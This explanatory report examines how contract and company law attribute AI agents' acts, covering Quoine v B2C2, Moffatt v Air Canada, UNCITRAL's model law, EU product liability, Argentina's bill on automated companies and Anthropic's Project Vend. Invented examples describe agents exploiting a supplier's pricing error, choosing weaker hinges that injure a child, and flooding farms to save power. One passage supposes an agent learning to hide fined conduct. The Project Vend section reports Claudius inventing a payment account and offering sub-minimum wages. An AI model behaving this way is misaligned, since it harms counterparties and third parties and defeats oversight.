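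Four of the five appeal judges rejected Quoine's defence, for two reasons. The first was that the defence required a mistake about the terms of the trades, and Pulsar and Tomita had been mistaken only about the circumstances. They had assumed that the exchange would work properly. Both sides' programs had calculated the price exactly as programmed.

The second reason concerned what B2C2 knew. Quoine asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night, where B2C2 would have seen at once that something was wrong. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to let their programs trade without a final check by a person. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. It could do only what its programmer had told it to, so the majority considered what the programmer knew.

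The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had written the program to exploit such a mistake. He needed to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. They also counted anything that he or the people running the program learned before the trades. Otherwise a company could discover a fault at an exchange and let its program profit from it.

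Nothing showed that Boonen had such knowledge. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had already lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He did not know that Quoine's program had stopped. At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but by then the trades were complete.

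### The dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, treated that e-mail as the key document. B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as a person looked at the trades, and he thought the law should not enforce a bargain merely because nobody had been awake to see it. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a fundamental error.

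Mance objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. It required Boonen either to have foreseen that night's trades or to have believed in advance that every trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. Both versions leave out market conditions at the time, which are normally the best evidence that a price is wrong. For example, if a seller offers goods at a price per pound that everyone else charges per piece, a buyer who knows the market will notice the mistake.

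The majority's rule provides certainty, which matters when programs resell things within minutes. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold just under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance would have dealt with such resales through equity, which lets a court refuse to undo a trade when doing so would harm an innocent third party. Nobody had argued that the resales prevented a reversal in this case.

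His test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate, but harder to apply to one that is double the market rate, which might result from a fault or a panic. Even so, he seems to have the better argument on these facts. B2C2 had not bargained for the windfall in any ordinary sense, and it could have returned to its earlier position at little cost.

### When nobody wrote the behaviour

The majority used "deterministic" in two senses that need not go together. In the strict sense, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. The judges also took the word to mean that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to new conditions. A Q-learning pricing program that has stopped exploring is deterministic in the strict sense, because it always picks the highest number in the relevant row of its table. But it learned those numbers itself, and its programmer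 may never have foreseen that they would lead it to punish price cuts. Conversely, a program that picks at random from three prices is not deterministic in the strict sense, though its author knows all three.

For the majority's reasoning, it therefore matters whether a person wrote the behaviour or the program learned it. The judges traced the output back to the programmer's reasons for it. A learned output can be traced back only to a reward and a training procedure. Someone who told a program to maximise profit did not thereby know that it would profit from other people's mistakes. The trial judge had anticipated some of this difficulty, remarking that the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

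The majority's other rule, which counts what the people running a program learn later, adapts better. Suppose an agent records in its notes that a certain seller's website miscalculates discounts. An employee who reads the note and leaves the agent running knows what is happening. Companies might tell employees not to read the notes, but the Singapore Court of Appeal treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so this would not protect a company that suspects a problem. If the agent's tactic of exploiting the error exists only in its weights, an employee would have to notice a pattern in the orders to learn of it.

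Mance's test avoids much of this trouble because it starts with the trade and does not depend on who, if anyone, thought of it beforehand.

### What other rules provide

The main American rules on electronic contracts are older than the Singapore case. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which a national body of lawyers drafted in 1999. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. Ordinary contract law determines what those terms are. The official comment on the definition of an electronic agent says that programs might one day learn through experience and modify their own instructions, and that courts could then interpret the definition to include them. Section 14 leaves the question of mistake to each state's other law.

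A Canadian case shows how little a court may need to know about the software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after their grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that Moffatt could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees refused the claim because the airline did not allow retroactive ones. Moffatt sought $880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*. Air Canada replied that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, and that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

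British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In the passage quoted by Sookman (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* reports that the airline had to pay $812.02 in all.

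Air Canada may never have meant to claim that its chatbot was a person, although commentators often cite the case as a rejection of AI personhood. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that an employee represented the airline and that apparently nobody gave evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who designed it. The tribunal did not have to consider a system that had learned something after its release. Its reasoning would probably apply to such a system too, because the tribunal asked whether the airline had been careful, not whether anyone knew of the wrong answer.

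UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, has since published a set of general rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, with a guide for legislators. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which recommends the law to governments, passed without a vote. A model law has no legal force until a state enacts it.

Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Finding that person may be difficult when one company develops a system, another hosts it and a third uses it to buy things. The guide lists five factors that may help:

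1. who deployed the system;
2. who controlled its settings and the action;
3. who benefited from the action;
4. the nature and purpose of the contract;
5. the usual practices of the trade and of the parties.

Article 8, which states may leave out, lets a party disown some unexpected actions. When a program acts for company A, company B cannot hold A to an action that A could not reasonably have expected if B knew or should have known that A did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. According to the guide, the article is mainly about systems whose output is hard to predict, but it also covers deterministic programs and simple programming errors.

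Article 8 comes closer to Mance's view than to the majority's, because it depends on what the other party should have known about the action itself. Even so, it might not have helped Quoine's customers. A court would have to decide what B2C2 should have known at midnight, when nobody was watching, and B2C2 could argue that the "irreversible" clause was an agreement to the contrary.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected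 behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Only individuals, not companies, can bring these claims, which cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. They do not cover property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial loss. Quoine's customers could not have used the directive to recover any bitcoin.

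### The agent that bought hinges

An invented case shows why the choice of rule matters. A furniture maker uses an agent to buy parts from a supplier that sells through its own software. The agent's reward is the money it saves against the list price, and regular training on the results of its past orders updates its weights. Hinges cost €1.00 each, or €0.40 in orders of 10,000 or more. The agent learns that if it orders 10,000 and cuts the order to 200 a few seconds later, the supplier's software still charges €0.40 each.

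Each such order saves €120. After 50 orders the supplier has lost €6,000, and one of its accountants notices. Nobody at the furniture maker had considered the tactic.

| Rule | Who is bound? | Who bears the €6,000? |
|---|---|---|
| *Quoine*, majority | Both companies | Probably the supplier |
| *Quoine*, dissent | Both, until a court sets the orders aside | The furniture maker, if the error would have been obvious |
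| US Act, section 14 | Both companies | Depends on state contract law |
| *Moffatt* | Not decided, but the furniture maker answers for what its agent says | The furniture maker, if careless about a false statement on which the supplier relied |
| Model Law with article 8 | The supplier may be able to disown the price | The furniture maker, if it should have known |
| Model Law without article 8 | Both companies | Depends on existing contract law |
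| EU directive | Not decided | Not covered |

Under the majority's approach, the supplier would face both obstacles that defeated Quoine. Its software had calculated the price as programmed, so a court might again find only a mistaken belief that the system worked. The supplier would also have to show that a person knew or should have known of the tactic. The programmer knew only that the agent would try to save money. Fifty orders of the same odd shape might show that the furniture maker's purchasing manager should have noticed, but one or two would not. Equity would help only if the supplier also showed unconscionable conduct.

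Mance would ask how the orders look to a trader who sees all of them. A 60 per cent discount is far less striking than a price 250 times too high, and some suppliers give loyal customers such terms. The immediate cut from 10,000 hinges to 200 is better evidence, because hardly any supplier would offer a bulk price on so few. Article 8 raises a similar question, although a court would still have to decide how closely a company must watch its own agent.

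The supplier can rely on *Moffatt* only if the agent made a false statement. An order for 10,000 hinges might imply an intention to buy them, and a message such as "we need 10,000 this month" would be a clearer statement. The supplier would also have to show that the furniture maker owed it a duty of care, which is harder between two companies negotiating a price than between an airline and a passenger asking about fares.

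The tactic could also go wrong. Suppose the supplier repairs its software so that customers can no longer reduce an order, and the agent is left with 10,000 hinges for €4,000. Even if the furniture maker could show that it could not reasonably have expected this, article 8 would not help, because the supplier had no reason to suspect anything about an ordinary bulk order. The furniture maker would have to pay. Section 14 and both opinions in *Quoine* would very likely lead to the same result.

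The EU directive would matter only if someone were hurt. Suppose the agent also learns to save money by choosing weaker hinges, and a cot collapses and injures a child. The family's simplest claim would be against the furniture maker, because the cot is defective whoever chose its hinges. A claim against the agent's developer would be harder, since the family would have to show that the agent was itself a defective product and had caused the injury. The developer could not expect to avoid liability merely by showing that the agent chose sound hinges when the agent was sold.

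### Attribution without status

None of these rules gives a program rights or duties of its own. UNCITRAL's guide calls automated systems tools with no independent will or legal personality. It explains that the Model Law avoids the words "autonomous" and "decision" in case readers infer that such systems have a will. A bill in Argentina takes up legal personhood for companies run by AI. Whatever the merits of such personhood, contract law does not require the agent to have it for the supplier to enforce the agent's orders.

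Attributing knowledge is harder than attributing acts. UNCITRAL considered a rule on a party's state of mind, but left the matter to judges because national laws vary so much. One suggestion during the drafting was to infer a person's intentions from the system's design and the circumstances in which they used it. This is close to the Singapore majority's approach and has the same weakness when the system learns.

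A court could go further and treat information in an agent's records as its owner's knowledge. That would remove the advantage of leaving the agent's notes unread, again without making the agent a person. The law often treats what employees learn at work as their employer's knowledge, even if they told nobody. But an employee can recognise a pricing error and report it, whereas a purchasing agent may have stored only that a certain sequence of orders is cheap, not that the supplier has made a mistake.

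People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could control it and foresee what it would do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that learns, so there may be no one whom it is fair to blame. Attribution can't remove this gap, because it decides only whose act something was. UNCITRAL's guide likewise separates attribution from liability.

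The furniture maker's case still exposes a gap. The company is bound by all 50 orders, so the parties are clear. But if the supplier has to prove knowledge or carelessness and nobody at the company had noticed the tactic, the supplier bears the loss from something no person chose. The company might have a claim against the agent's developer, but it has little reason to bring one while the agent is saving it money.

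Making companies pay for everything their agents do would close the gap, but it would also make them insure their customers and suppliers against bad software. A milder remedy would be to make the company return its gain. The furniture maker would pay back the €6,000 it never set out to save, even if nobody was at fault. In *Quoine* the majority rejected a claim of this kind, for unjust enrichment, because the contracts were valid and B2C2 was entitled to what it received under them. To order repayment, a court would therefore first have to set the contracts aside, as Mance proposed.

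## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI, and the argument over legal personhood

The furniture maker that bought cheap hinges had owners, managers and employees, and its agent was only one of its tools. A bill that Argentina's government sent to the Senate at the end of May 2026 provides for companies in which agents do all the ordinary work. Newspapers wrote of companies "without humans", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned against making AI agents legal persons. The bill's text is more conventional than these reactions and President Javier Milei's own description suggest.

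### What the bill grants

The bill would replace the companies law of 1972, and only a few of its 277 articles concern AI. Article 14 of the government's draft of 28 May, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an "automated company" as a company of any ordinary type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare in its statutes that it operates this way and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same definition from the bill as filed.

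The company is the legal person, as with any other registered company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that a program such as ChatGPT would not acquire legal personality. The program would remain a tool, as it is under UNCITRAL's model law.

The draft also keeps people in the company. Under article 1, a company exists only if one or more persons undertake to contribute to it. Such a person may be another company, so the human owner can be several steps away, but the draft bans hidden owners and front men. Article 88 gives management to one or more human or legal persons, who may not delegate the post. If the manager is a company, article 92 requires it to appoint a human to do the job. Managers may let AI make decisions, but under article 102 they remain responsible and must configure the system and supervise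 its results.

iProfesional reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read the bill as allowing AI agents to sit on boards. Article 88 seems to rule this out. However, article 2 makes the law's rules defaults that owners can replace in the company's statutes, except where a rule is mandatory, and in case of doubt a rule counts as a default. The draft doesn't state which kind article 88 is. The researchers may therefore have a point, which legislators could remove with one sentence.

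The bill also creates a type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Members of a DAO usually hold digital tokens, and software carries out some or all of its rules, often on a ledger shared among many computers. Under the draft, a DAO needs at least one human legal representative, and its software must link every holding to an identified person. The DAO is liable with its assets for anything its software does automatically. Its representative is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the statutes or instructions. Inspectors would need a court order to examine parts of the software that are trade secrets, which could make it harder to find out why something went wrong.

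In nearly all companies, owners risk only what they promised to contribute, and they can set the company's capital at any amount. These two rules matter most for the people an automated company might harm.

### "Companies without humans"

Article 14 of Argentina's draft law describes a company without human staff, but the draft does require a manager. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) is typical of the Argentine headlines. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* goes further and is wrong, because a manager is a boss.

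The president encouraged the broader reading. According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), his 3 June column in the *Financial Times*, "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself", announced a new category of "non-human corporations". He compared the category's importance to that of the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602 and an early case of limited liability. The Nerve quotes him as writing that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required".

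The draft doesn't provide for that. A program is not a person under Argentine law, so it can't be one of the "one or more persons" in article 1. Many small companies exist mainly on paper, so a company with an owner but no employees is an extreme version of something familiar. A company that no human owns, even indirectly, would be a much bigger change, and most of the dispute that followed was about companies of this kind.

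### Through committee

On 24 June the minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before the Senate's committee on general legislation. El Litoral's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reports that he described automated companies as a type of ordinary share company, with the same obligations but with programs or robots running daily operations. He hoped they would settle and pay corporate tax in Argentina while doing business worldwide. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him as saying there was no reason to think they would be less safe. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies inspectorate, told senators that automated companies would face "all the same controls".

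That is true of registration and accounts. But staff also act as a check on an ordinary company, as when a bookkeeper reports a fraud or a driver refuses to take out an unsafe van. An automated company would have the same legal duties but fewer people who could notice a breach.

Senator Martín Soria, of the Peronist opposition, accused the government of turning the country into a laboratory of "wild deregulation". His colleague Jorge Capitanich demanded a human legal representative, a minimum capital, compulsory insurance for high-risk activities, technical audits, preserved records of what the algorithms had done, and meaningful human review. The hearing ended without a committee report.

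According to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026), the committee took up the bill again on 11 August. During that month's hearings Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that the bill would require a human or legal person to take responsibility for these companies. The draft already required human or legal persons as managers and a human representative for every DAO. Bullrich's main addition was a requirement that management include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* called her announcement a 180-degree turn, which it was compared with Milei's column, but it changed the draft much less.

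The wording was still open. If the final version lets a company be the responsible person without requiring a human being to act for it, one empty company could be legally responsible for another.

About four months after the bill arrived, the Senate had still not set a date for debating it, Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* reported. By then the inspectorate had introduced some less controversial parts of the reform by resolution, including electronic company addresses and contributions in cryptocurrency, but automated companies and DAOs still depended on the bill. Many other bills were ahead of it. One of them, an electoral reform that was already waiting in June, passed the Senate only in late November, according to Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026). A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de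 Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

### Milei and Harari

Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. He accepted that non-human corporations might create enormous wealth, but objected that legal personality is an all-purpose key that would also open the financial, economic and political systems (quoted in La Nación, 2026). Such a company could, among other things, own property, hire workers, sue people and donate money, he wrote in the piece, reprinted by Ratopati as *AI Legal Personhood*. Within days Milei answered that a legal framework would make these companies easier to regulate. He wrote that giving AI agents legal personhood "does not mean launching the Judgment Day of Terminator", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei,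 Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*.

Milei's claim about regulation has some merit. Someone who loses money to an agent that trades through an anonymous account has nobody to sue. A registered company has a name, an address and accounts, so a court can fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. Article 17 of the draft requires the liquidation of any company whose main and continuing activity is criminal.

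But this is an argument for registration, and the law could make each agent's owner register it and still pay for all the damage it does. Milei rejects this, calling limited liability "a precondition" for such entities to exist. He is probably right that few people would let an agent trade unattended if they could lose their house over it, but that reluctance is useful when the agent is dangerous.

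Harari's argument is stronger against the column than against the bill. Companies can already own property and go to court, but they are restrained partly because people own and manage them, and the bill would still require human owners and managers. The danger he describes would arise if the owners disappeared, or if they and the managers let an agent decide everything and only collected the profits. The bill forbids managers from handing over every decision, but outsiders would find this hard to detect while the company was doing well.

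Another objection is that no human being inside such a company would fear punishment. Fear may not be necessary, since a Q-learning program rewarded for profit would move away from conduct that regularly led to fines. But a real fine usually comes once, long after the act. Most deployed agents have fixed weights, and one that kept learning might learn to hide the conduct rather than stop it. Dissolving the company wouldn't affect the model, and the owner could install it in a new company the next day.

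### A company with few assets

Suppose two investors put $10,000 into a company called Riego Automatizada, whose AI agents open and close the irrigation gates of 200 farms. Over three years it pays the investors $400,000 in profits. Then an agent finds that it can save electricity by pumping all the water on one night a week. The fields flood and the farmers lose crops worth $2 million, but the company has only $30,000 left.

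The farmers know whom to sue, as Milei promised. They win, but recover one and a half cents for each dollar they lost. A fine would have to come out of the same $30,000, and dissolving the company would not add to that sum.

The farmers could try suing the people behind the company. Under article 101 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional draft, managers are liable only if they were at fault, so the farmers would have to show, for example, that nobody had supervised the agent's pumping schedule. Even if they succeeded, the manager might not have $2 million either. Article 3 lets a court disregard a company's separate legal status when someone uses the company to frustrate the rights of others, even without proof that they meant to defraud anyone. But courts are to do this sparingly, and since article 30 lets owners choose any capital they like, a small capital alone would probably not justify it.

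The investors do risk losing the company's remaining $30,000. Suppose a safety check on the gates costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

| | Without the check | With the check | Saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss to everyone ($2 million at stake) | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Average yearly loss to the investors ($30,000 at stake) | $1,500 | $300 | $1,200 |

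The check is well worth its cost, but not to the investors, who would spend $20,000 to save $1,200. They would also lose its future profits if the company closed, though they could start another company for $10,000.

Capitanich's compulsory insurance would change this. An insurer that covered the full $2 million would have to charge about $100,000 a year without the check and $20,000 with it, before its own costs. The investors would then save $80,000 in premiums by spending $20,000 on the check. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and verify that the check takes place, which is difficult for a new kind of agent with no record of past losses. A minimum capital requirement is simpler to enforce, but one high enough to cover such a flood would keep most small companies out of the market.

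A company with human staff could flood the same fields and leave the same $30,000, and the law accepts that risk to encourage investment. Automation could increase the risk by removing people, such as a night watchman, who might have seen the water and closed the gates. Companies without staff are also cheap to set up in large numbers. The investors could divide the 200 farms among 20 companies, all running the same model, so that a single fault could flood every farm and leave all 20 companies unable to pay.

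PYMNTS cites a critic who called the proposal "programmed impunity", in which people keep the gains and shift the responsibility onto machines. In this example, the farmers are left with the loss and none of it falls on the machines.

### Older proposals

Lawyers were discussing legal personhood for AI long before any AI could run a company. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether a program could be a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that a program could not compensate people for its mistakes, but Solum replied that it could be insured. Another was that it might lack the judgement to handle unforeseen events. Solum thought experience with such systems should settle the matter.

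In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. They included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the idea of electronic persons in an open letter. They thought it overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because a company has people who represent and direct it. By 2020 the Parliament had taken the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

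The experts' point about companies counts in favour of the Argentine draft, provided the people behind the company do some directing.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued from 2014 onwards that existing law might already allow a company with no owner. Someone forms a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that it will act as a certain program determines, and then withdraws. If the company can survive without members, the program now controls a legal person that no one owns. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would read the statutes this way, and under the usual American model law a company dissolves if it has no members for 90 days. The possibility still matters for Argentina, because legislators who want every such company to have a human owner must cover what happens when the owner leaves, as well as who owns the company when it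 is formed.

In *Digital Personhood?* (2018), Gunther Teubner opposed full personhood for software agents, although his theory of how something comes to be treated as an actor might have suggested he would support it. He reasoned that these agents act for people and companies, not in their own interest, so they need only the legal capacities their tasks require. He distinguished three risks and proposed a different status for each. This report adds the irrigation examples.

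| Risk | Example | Teubner's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: an agent does something its user did not decide | An agent moves all pumping to one night | The agent counts as an assistant, and its user answers for its wrongful acts |
| Association: people and software work so closely that nobody can separate their contributions | A farmer and an agent keep correcting each other's settings | The law attributes the act to the association, and those who take part in it share the liability |
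| Network: connected systems cause harm that nobody can trace to one of them | The agents of many companies react to one another and drain a river | A common fund, paid for by the industry, compensates the victims |

Article 14 deals with the first of these risks. It mentions neither fault nor knowledge, so a company might have to pay for damage that nobody there could have foreseen. That would help with the hinge supplier's problem if a court accepted that an unfairly low price is damage. But article 14 covers only companies without staff, so a company that needed even one employee for its ordinary work would fall under the general law instead. The draft does not resolve the case of the river.

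In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that a society can assign separately. They argue that a society can decide which of these would solve a practical problem without first finding out whether an AI is conscious. One of their models is maritime law, which lets a creditor bring a claim against a ship and have it seized when the debtor is out of reach overseas. An AI agent whose owner can't be found could similarly be held answerable without gaining a right to vote or to be left running.

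A ship is worth seizing because it is valuable and there is only one of it, but a copy of a program may be worth nothing to a creditor. This kind of liability would therefore need a deposit or an insurance policy to take the place of the ship.

By contrast, the American states of Idaho (in 2022) and Utah (in 2024) passed laws that prevent courts and agencies from recognising AI, animals or parts of the natural environment as legal persons. These laws would hardly affect a company like Riego Automatizada, because the company is already a legal person and nobody is claiming personhood for the program. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 is more relevant to the Argentine question, since it would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or officers.

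### Can an agent run a firm?

Article 14 assumes that agents can do a company's ordinary work. Anthropic tested this on a small scale with the company Andon Labs, and described the first results in *Project Vend* (2025). For about a month that spring, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claudius kept notes, but its weights did not change.

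The business started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius did not take the offer. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced the end of discounts, but it was offering them again within days. On 1 April it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

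Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests when it ran a shop.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It had better tools for research and for tracking customers and costs, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour Cash approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The compulsory checks seem to have helped more than the chief executive did.

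The *Wall Street Journal* put a similar machine in its newsroom, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly everything, including a games console. The agent ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

These customers were unusually keen to trick the shop, which made the test harder than ordinary trade. The tiny sums and human help with the physical work made it easier. More capable models have since replaced the 2025 models used in the test, so the losses are a poor guide to what an agent could earn now.

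In the second phase, Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance until an employee mentioned that a 1958 federal law bans trading in onion futures. In an automated company, the manager whom article 102 requires to supervise the agent would have to catch such a contract.
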